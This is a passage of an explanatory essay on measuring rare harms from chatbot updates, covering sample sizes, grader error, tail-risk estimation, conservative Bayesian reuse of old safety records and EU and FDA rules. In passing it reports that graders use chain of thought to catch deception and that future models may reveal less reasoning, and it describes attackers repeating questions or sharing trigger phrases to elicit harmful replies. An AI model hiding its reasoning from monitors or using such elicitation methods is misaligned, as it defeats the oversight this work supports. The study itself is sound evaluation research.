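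A single harmful conversation raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need 470,000 conversations to support the claim of one in 100,000. The conversations also have to be independent. If the bank replays 1,000 recorded questions 300 times each, it gets 300,000 replies but tests only 1,000 questions.

### Comparing two models

It takes even more traffic to show that the challenger causes more harm than the champion. The table uses the sample-size formula from the loan test, with a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The last column assumes the bank splits all its conversations evenly between the two models.

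| Change to detect | Conversations per model | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| User approval rises from 50% to 51% | 39,000 | 8 days |
| Harm rises from 100 to 200 per 100,000 | 24,000 | 5 days |
| Harm rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000 | 240,000 | 7 weeks |
| Harm rises from 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.4 million | 16 months |
| Harm rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per 100,000 | 24 million | 13 years |

A harm that is ten times rarer needs a test ten times larger. In the 16-month test, the bank would expect about 24 harmful conversations with the champion and 47 with the challenger. Those 71 cases are enough to tell the models apart, but the bank has to search nearly five million conversations to find them.

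A test designed to measure approval is almost useless for detecting rare harms. With 39,000 conversations per model, the bank would expect 0.4 harmful conversations with the champion and 0.8 with the challenger. The difference would be statistically significant only if the challenger had at least six and the champion had none, or if the result was similarly lopsided. That would happen about once in 9,000 tests. The challenger would have to be more than 20 times as harmful as the champion for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

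If the bank already knew the champion's rate exactly, it would need only about a million conversations with the challenger and none with the champion. Running both models on the same recorded conversations, as in a shadow run, also reduces the number needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. A single harmful conversation may even be enough to decide that the challenger isn't ready, if the bank's engineers can work out why the chatbot gave the advice.

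### The detection threshold in OpenAI's study

Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations after its release. They wanted to be able to say that any new kind they hadn't found must be rare. To work out how rare, they used four numbers:

- a sample of about 700,000 conversations
- a minimum of 10 appearances before they could count on the audit to find a new kind
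- a maximum of 10 new kinds
- a 5% chance of missing any kind that was at least as common as the threshold

Dividing the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the lowest rate at which a kind of misbehaviour has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With N conversations and a rate of p, the condition is

Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05 / 10, summing over k from 0 to 9

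where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations from N. The answer is about 2.9 per 100,000. A kind of misbehaviour this common would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and would appear fewer than ten times by bad luck only once in 200 samples.

The limit of ten new kinds is a guess, but it makes little difference. The threshold would be 2.2 per 100,000 if there could be only one new kind, and 3.4 if there could be a hundred. Requiring ten appearances matters more, since the threshold would be about 0.8 if one appearance were enough.

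The calculation's weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. If the audit detected only half of the examples and had to detect ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it didn't classify a behaviour as harmful, no sample would be large enough. So far, the audit has been tested only on calculator hacking, and it passed.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations. If the assumptions are right, any new kind was rarer than 2.9 per 100,000. In a service that gives a million replies a day, that could still mean 28 cases a day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

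### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, the calculations assume that someone can tell which conversations are harmful. In practice, nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies rely on graders, which make mistakes. Suppose the bank's grader catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a million conversations would give these results:

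| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 |

Over 99% of the flags are wrong, and the measured rate is about 100 times the true one. If the true rate doubled, flags would rise from 1,009 to 1,018, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 30 either way. To detect the doubling by counting flags, the bank would need about 200 million conversations per model instead of 2.4 million. Even then, a slight change in the challenger's writing style could raise the false alarm rate from 0.100% to 0.102%, adding more flags than the doubling would.

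The bank can fix most of this by having people read the flagged conversations. At two minutes each, 1,009 would take about 34 hours. Finding the harmful conversation that the grader missed is much harder, because it is hidden among nearly a million harmless ones. The bank could instead test the grader on conversations that experts have judged harmful, although these may be more obvious than those in real use. If the grader catches 60% of harmful conversations, 300,000 clean results show only that fewer than one in 60,000 conversations is harmful.

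OpenAI's graders must be much more accurate than the bank's on harmless conversations, at least for some categories. The measured rate of extremism for GPT-5.2 was only 0.9 per 100,000 replies, including any false alarms, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged more than about one reply in 100,000. The rate doesn't show how many cases the grader missed. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's chain of thought to detect deception, and that future models' chains of thought may reveal less of their reasoning.

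### What aircraft and cars have taught engineers

Engineers who build safety-critical software have struggled with this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the civil aircraft limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

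They asked how much someone with no other knowledge of a program could learn by running it without a failure. If it has run for t₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 114 years.

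Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures became 3.6 times as long, but only after total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again. Likewise, a company that retrains its chatbot to remove one rare harm needs another long test to be confident that the retraining hasn't introduced a new one.

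Littlewood and Strigini accepted that extremely reliable software might be possible. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But nobody can demonstrate this reliability until a product has been in use for a very long time, so they suggested designing the wider system not to depend on such a claim. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed.

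The bank could similarly show that its chatbot gives dangerous payment advice less than once in 10,000 conversations, and that a separate program, which holds suspicious payments for review, misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the payments it should hold. This would take only about 30,000 tests of the chatbot and 3,000 of the other program, all without a failure. If the two failures were independent, the combined rate would be below one in 10 million. But Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming independence, because a case that is difficult for one program is often difficult for another. For example, a thief whose story convinces the chatbot may also have made the payment look ordinary.

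Road testing of self-driving cars raises the same problem. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Google once presented 1.4 million miles of road testing to the US Congress as evidence of safety. Even with no fatalities, that would show only that the fatal accident rate was below about 200 times the human rate.

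Zhao and colleagues calculated that 69 million miles could be enough if engineers were already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver. If they were only 10% sure, they would need 476 million. Companies also update the cars during testing, and a fatal accident might lead to a redesign that made the earlier miles irrelevant.

Another option is to count a milder, more frequent event. For self-driving cars, this might be a disengagement, when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating fewer disengagements as proof of greater safety. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and fail to take over when they should, and a company judged on disengagements has a reason to reduce those instead of accidents. The bank could likewise count customers who receive vague fraud warnings, but it would first need evidence that vague warnings and dangerous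 advice rise and fall together.

### Estimating the tail from smaller samples

Researchers have recently tried to estimate the rates of rare failures without waiting for the failures to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when a failure is much rarer than one in n, where n is the number of samples, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true rate is one in 10 billion or far lower. They tested alternatives on very small language models by estimating how often each model would produce a particular word or word fragment. They had measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using over four billion runs. With only about 65,000 runs, their methods beat ordinary sampling. However, they used artificial inputs generated by exact rules, and nobody has such rules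 for what customers will ask.

A model's answers vary, so a question it usually refuses may occasionally produce a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude models and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each question in a small test set. They then used the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. The forecast relies on a pattern in which the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

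For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces harm with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.7 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 questions would produce harm about 2% of the time.

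When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value, which is a wide margin for a release decision. Across all the misuse experiments, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the results. Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

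Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a method closer to the weighting that lenders apply to randomly accepted borrowers. They changed a model's internal activity to make harmful answers much more likely, collected answers from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = chance that the original model writes this answer / chance that the unsafe version does

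The average, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would cause harm. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1/2,000 as likely to write each of them. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model instead, the researchers would have a 95% chance of seeing no harm.

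Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per question. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a sample that size contains only one harmful answer on average, so the check is weakest for the rarest harms. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a bank that rents its chatbot from a supplier probably doesn't have. If the unsafe version rarely produces a particular kind of harm, the estimate will usually leave that harm out.

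Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. They accurately predicted the worst-case risk for unseen questions, but they split the reworded questions at random, so many of the "unseen" ones were probably variations of questions they had already tested.

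For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, is as likely as nine steps in a row that each have a one-in-ten chance of following the last. In tests on the same kind of very small models that Wu and Hilton used, this method often beat the strongest existing one when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the existing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Other methods sometimes returned zero because their search found no input that caused the failure.

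### Attackers and new capabilities

All of these methods assume that future conversations will resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may adapt to the model. Suppose a strange combination of words makes the bank's chatbot reveal another customer's account details, and customers type it by accident once in 10 million conversations. The bank could run 300,000 conversations without a leak and correctly conclude that the rate was below one in 100,000. If someone then posted the words online and 1,000 people tried them in a day, the rate that day would be nearly one in ten, even though the chatbot had not changed.

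Attackers can also ask the same question repeatedly. If a question produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, someone who asks it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one. In tests by Angell and colleagues, a small model from Meta gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it gave its single most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts at each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

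New capabilities break the assumption even when no one means harm. Suppose the new chatbot can move money between accounts and the old one could not. Customers rarely asked the old chatbot to move money, so even 30 million recorded conversations would show almost nothing about how the new one handles transfers. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that forecasts would remain accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. The tail-estimation methods would not help either if the recorded questions never called for the new ability.

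The bank could ask its staff to search for ways to make the chatbot send money to the wrong person. A successful attempt would show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. Jones and colleagues note that deliberate searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others. The bank could also limit how much the chatbot can transfer in a day, which would cap daily losses whatever the true failure rate.

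## When does the old model's safety record count for the new one?

Testing the new chatbot for very rare harms could take the bank years, but the bank already has a long record for the old one. Suppose that in three million conversations the old chatbot never told a customer that a payment to a thief was safe. By the rule of three, its rate of that harm is probably below one in a million. The new chatbot is a retrained version of the old one, and the engineers believe it is no worse. If they are right, its rate is probably below one in a million too, and it hardly needs testing for that harm.

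The engineers cannot get that belief from the two records alone. Suppose they test the new chatbot on 300,000 conversations and find no harm there either. If they know nothing else about either chatbot, and every possible rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the new one is no worse is

new record / (old record + new record) = 300,000 / 3,300,000 = 9%.

The old chatbot looks safer because its longer clean record is better evidence of a low failure rate. To conclude that the new one is no worse, we therefore need other evidence, such as how the engineers built it or how the two chatbots compare on the same cases.

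### Putting a number on "no worse"

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much weight such a belief deserves. They had in mind systems like the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, where a new program takes over the same job from an old one. Their method is Bayesian: it starts from how sure the engineers are before a test and updates this with the results. Engineers can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so they make only a few statements, and the calculation uses the worst case compatible with them. This is why the method is called conservative Bayesian inference.

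The steps below use the paper's illustrative numbers, with a failure meaning a conversation that causes serious harm.

1. Let a be the old chatbot's unknown failure rate and b the new one's.
2. From the old record, the bank is 99% sure that a is at most one in 1,000.
3. From its knowledge of the update, the bank is 90% sure that b is no higher than a.
4. The 1% doubt and the 10% doubt may concern different situations, so the bank can be only 89% sure that both statements are true. If they are, b is at most one in 1,000. In the other 11% of cases the bank has said nothing about b, so the worst possibility is a chatbot that fails every time. The expected failure rate, which is the average over all these possibilities, could then be as high as 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 11%.
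5. The bank tests the new chatbot and sees no failures. A chatbot that always failed could not have passed, so the method moves the 11% to the rate that now gives the worst average. After ten clean tests, this is about one in 10, and after 1,000 it is about one in 500.

The table shows the highest expected rate that is still compatible with the bank's beliefs, in failures per 100,000 conversations.

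| Clean tests of the new chatbot | 90% sure it is no worse | 100% sure it is no worse | 90% sure it is no worse, and 50% sure the old one never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,089 | 1,099 | 11,049 |
| 10 | 513 | 135 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 100 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 4 |

A few clean tests make a large difference, but in the middle columns no number of them brings the rate below 100 per 100,000, or one in 1,000. This is because the bank said only that the old chatbot's rate was at most one in 1,000. It might be exactly that, and a new chatbot that is "no worse" might have the same rate.

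The bank can lower the floor by stating more of what it believes about the old chatbot. In the last column, it also assigns a 50% chance that the old chatbot has no faults at all. That might be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but hardly for a language model. A more realistic option is to use the old record to estimate how likely each possible rate is. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's rate again averages about 100 per 100,000 but has some chance of being much lower. The floor is then about 10 per 100,000 with 90% confidence in "no worse", and about 1 per 100,000 with 99% confidence.

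Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to start from the old system's estimated failure rates and update them with the new system's tests. This holds even if the engineer is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, this shortcut gives an expected failure rate of about 8 per 100,000 after 10,000 clean tests, but the expected rate could be as high as 14. Suppose the old system failed once in 100 times and the update improved this to once in 4,000. The new system is better, but it is also much more likely to get through 10,000 tests without a failure, so passing them is weaker evidence about its failure rate.

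### How many miles the old version saves

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the same approach to self-driving cars. As in the earlier road-testing example, engineers are 90% sure that the old version is 100 times safer than a human driver, and 69 million miles without a death make them 95% sure that it is at least as safe as one. The company then updates the software. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the worst case divides their belief between three possibilities:

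| Old version | New version | Belief before any driving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times safer than a human driver | The same | 89% |
| Slightly worse than a human driver | The same | 10% |
| Almost perfect | Slightly worse than a human driver | 1% |

The old version's 69 million clean miles make the middle row less likely but don't affect the bottom row, since an almost perfect car would also have a clean record. With those miles, the engineers are about 94% sure that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver. Another 19 million clean miles by the new version raise this to 95%.

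The saving in test miles shrinks quickly as doubt about the new version grows. If the engineers are certain that it is no worse than the old one, it needs no miles of its own. With 95% confidence, the same formula gives about 73 million miles, and with 80%, Zhao and colleagues give about 170 million. That is more than the 69 million the old version needed, because the engineers started with a strong belief about the old version's safety but believe only that the new one is no worse. If they had good independent reasons to be 90% sure that the new version was also 100 times safer than a human, they would do better to test it from scratch.

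More miles by the old version cannot make up for a weak belief. If the engineers were only 80% confident, the rows in the table would become 70%, 10% and 20%. Even if the old record ruled out the middle row, they could be only 70 / (70 + 20), or 78%, sure of the new version before it had been driven.

Beyond a certain point, more miles without a death in the old version reduce the engineers' confidence in the new one. After billions of such miles, the old version looks more like the almost perfect car in the bottom row, where the new version is unsafe, than the very safe car in the top row. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, found that confidence peaked when the old version had driven between about 460 and 530 million miles in their examples. They accept that it is odd to believe that a superb old version makes a bad new one more likely. But the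 engineers' stated beliefs don't rule this out, so the engineers would need evidence for an additional belief that does.

### Reasons to believe it

Salako and colleagues also consider what could justify the claim that a new system is no worse than the old one. One of the best reasons is an added safety check. If the bank keeps its chatbot and adds a program that blocks some dangerous answers, any dangerous answer that still reaches a customer would have reached one before. The new system's failures are then a subset of the old system's, so its failure rate can't be higher, whatever the old rate was. Some doubt remains because the added program could cause problems of its own.

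Fixing a known fault is weaker evidence, because the fix can introduce a new fault. Building the system with a better method is also imperfect evidence, because such methods produce better systems on average, but a particular system may be an exception.

Retraining a language model is more like using a better method than adding a check, because the new model can fail on cases the old one got right. Sheng and Lu's tests found such cases, which are called negative flips.

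The engineers still need a number for their confidence. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made things worse. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 300 earlier updates, none of them worse, to show that fewer than 1% of its updates are worse, or about 60 to show fewer than 5%. It would also need to know whether each of those updates had been worse, which is hard to tell when the harm occurs once in a million conversations. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on this belief. A company that claims 99% should therefore have to explain how it got that number.

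Moderate confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one may not help show that it is safe. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that each version meets its safety target. Salako and colleagues found that the engineers can then be equally confident in the new version whether they are 10% sure, 90% sure or anywhere in between that it is no worse. By their formula, the old version's clean miles don't raise that confidence within this range either.

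The conclusion also depends on how engineers state their belief. Being 95% confident that the old version meets the required level and the new one is no worse supports a stronger conclusion than being 95% confident only that the new one is no worse. Salako and colleagues warn engineers to choose the statement that fits their evidence, and call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever gives the best result.

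### What live comparisons add

A shadow run can provide some of this evidence. The bank's two fraud models made the same decision on 98% of payments, so any additional harm from the challenger must come from the other 2%. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random disagreements and find no case in which the challenger's decision would have caused serious harm. The rate of such cases is then below about one in 1,000 disagreements, or one in 50,000 payments overall. Reviewers would have to check 150,000 randomly sampled payments to get the same assurance.

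This is more useful than a belief that the challenger is no worse, because it allows for the challenger being slightly worse and limits how much worse it can be. It works only for harms that a reviewer can trace to a single decision. An account freeze depends on a series of scores, so the bank would have to compare the freezes that each model would have caused.

The method saves much less work with chatbots, because two models almost never write the same answer. The bank could use a grader to decide which answers amount to the same advice, but the limit would then depend on how often the grader missed a dangerous difference. The method would save more work if the bank had changed only the hardware and most answers were still identical.

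A champion–challenger test adds evidence about how people respond, such as whether customers act on bad advice. For common harms, it can show directly that the new model is no worse. For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, usually neither group will have a case. If the groups are the same size and the bank knows nothing else, the formula at the start of this section then gives a 50% chance that the new model is no worse, the same as before the test.

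### When the record does not carry over

The old chatbot's safety record doesn't cover abilities it lacked, such as transferring money, so the bank should split the safety claim in two. For questions that both chatbots can answer, it can use the old record together with its belief that the new one is no worse. For transfers, it has no earlier record to use. If 5% of conversations involve a transfer, and the bank wants wrong transfers in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations, it has to show that fewer than one transfer in 5,000 goes wrong, which takes 15,000 transfers without an error.

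The old record may also lose its value when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. The engineers wrongly thought the new rocket would be no harder on the unit, and the first Ariane 5 broke up shortly after launch in 1996.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied a milder change. In their invented example, a self-driving car has been tested in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations, such as heavy traffic in poor light, make up 14% of what it meets in winter and 9% in summer. The researchers therefore assumed 90% confidence that the car is no less safe in summer. They found that 1,000 failure-free winter situations were worth about as much as 120 failure-free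 summer ones, and that further winter driving added less and less.

With 200 summer situations without a failure, the winter record raised the guaranteed confidence that the car's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 situations from 84% to 90%. The 90% figure looks too high, since the formula of Salako and colleagues gives only about 85% for the same inputs. Comparing the seasons is also easier than most comparisons, because weather and traffic statistics show in advance which one is harder. The bank has no similar figures for how customers will use a more capable chatbot. The researchers left software updates for later work.

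How the old record classifies failures also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered the software that decides when a car should intervene to avoid danger. This software can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. The researchers found that records that don't separate these two kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when engineers try to use them cautiously. The bank would have the same problem if its log recorded both a wrong branch address and advice to pay a thief only as "chatbot error".

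### Europe's "similarly safe" models

For the most advanced AI models, the European Union allows a limited version of the argument that an old model's safety record counts for a new one. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

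*Safety & Security Chapter*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute reproduces, commits signatories to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They must identify the serious risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again. They don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so some of the work on an old model can count for a new one.

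The code goes further for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Signatories must normally have independent outside experts evaluate their models, but they can skip this step for a similarly safe model, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison is based on benchmark results and on characteristics such as architecture. A company usually has this information only about its own models, so the reference model will tend to be one of its earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report if the model is "similarly safe or safer". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on such models in an example framework that companies can adapt.

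Two companies could see the same small gap between two models' benchmark results and disagree about whether the results were "comparable", unless each had fixed a non-inferiority margin and the tests beforehand.

Benchmarks are a reasonable way to judge risks that depend mainly on a model's capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. If the new model is no more capable than one already on sale, releasing it probably adds little danger. Benchmarks are weaker evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary use, as the poor forecasts from OpenAI's challenging prompts showed. A retrained model with the same architecture and similar scores could therefore behave worse, yet it might not get an outside evaluation.

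### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks manufacturers to plan for updates before it approves the original device. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application when a software change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, as the consultancy McDermott+ explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer can avoid this for changes it described in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

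A notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, lists what the FDA recommends that a plan contain:

- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make to the AI software
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. A hypothetical plan for the kidney model that Kwong and colleagues tested might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on images from new scanners. The new version would have to catch at least 97% of blocked kidneys in a fixed set of images and flag no more healthy ones than the old version did. These requirements resemble a promotion rule, except that a regulator reviews them before anyone has trained the challenger.

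Under this arrangement, each new version has to pass the tests in the plan, so the old version's safety record does not count as proof that the new one is safe. The tests and margins may differ between devices, so the protection depends on how demanding the approved plan is. The plan covers only the changes it describes. If the kidney model's manufacturer wanted it to detect tumours as well, and the plan did not mention tumours, the normal rule on new applications would apply.

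### No worse, or safe enough

"No worse than the old model" is a relative standard, while "safe enough" is an absolute one. Suppose the bank decides that its chatbot may give dangerous payment advice in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations. If an update lowers the rate from 5 to 4 per 100,000, the new chatbot is safer than the old one but not safe enough. If an update raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per 100,000, the new chatbot is less safe than the old one but still safe enough.

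Regulators use both relative and absolute standards. Littlewood and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and an FDA process that approves a new medical device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The EU code's main test is absolute because it requires risks to be acceptable, though each company writes and justifies its own criteria for this. The code's "similarly safe" provision adds a relative test, but the reference model must already comply with the code.

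A relative standard is easier to apply, because the bank can measure a difference between two models without agreeing on how much harm is tolerable. It also prevents a company from using up a generous safety allowance. But many small permitted losses add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next. A relative standard also doesn't account for how much people use the model. If the new chatbot is as safe per conversation as the old one but handles ten times as many conversations, ten times as many customers will get dangerous advice.
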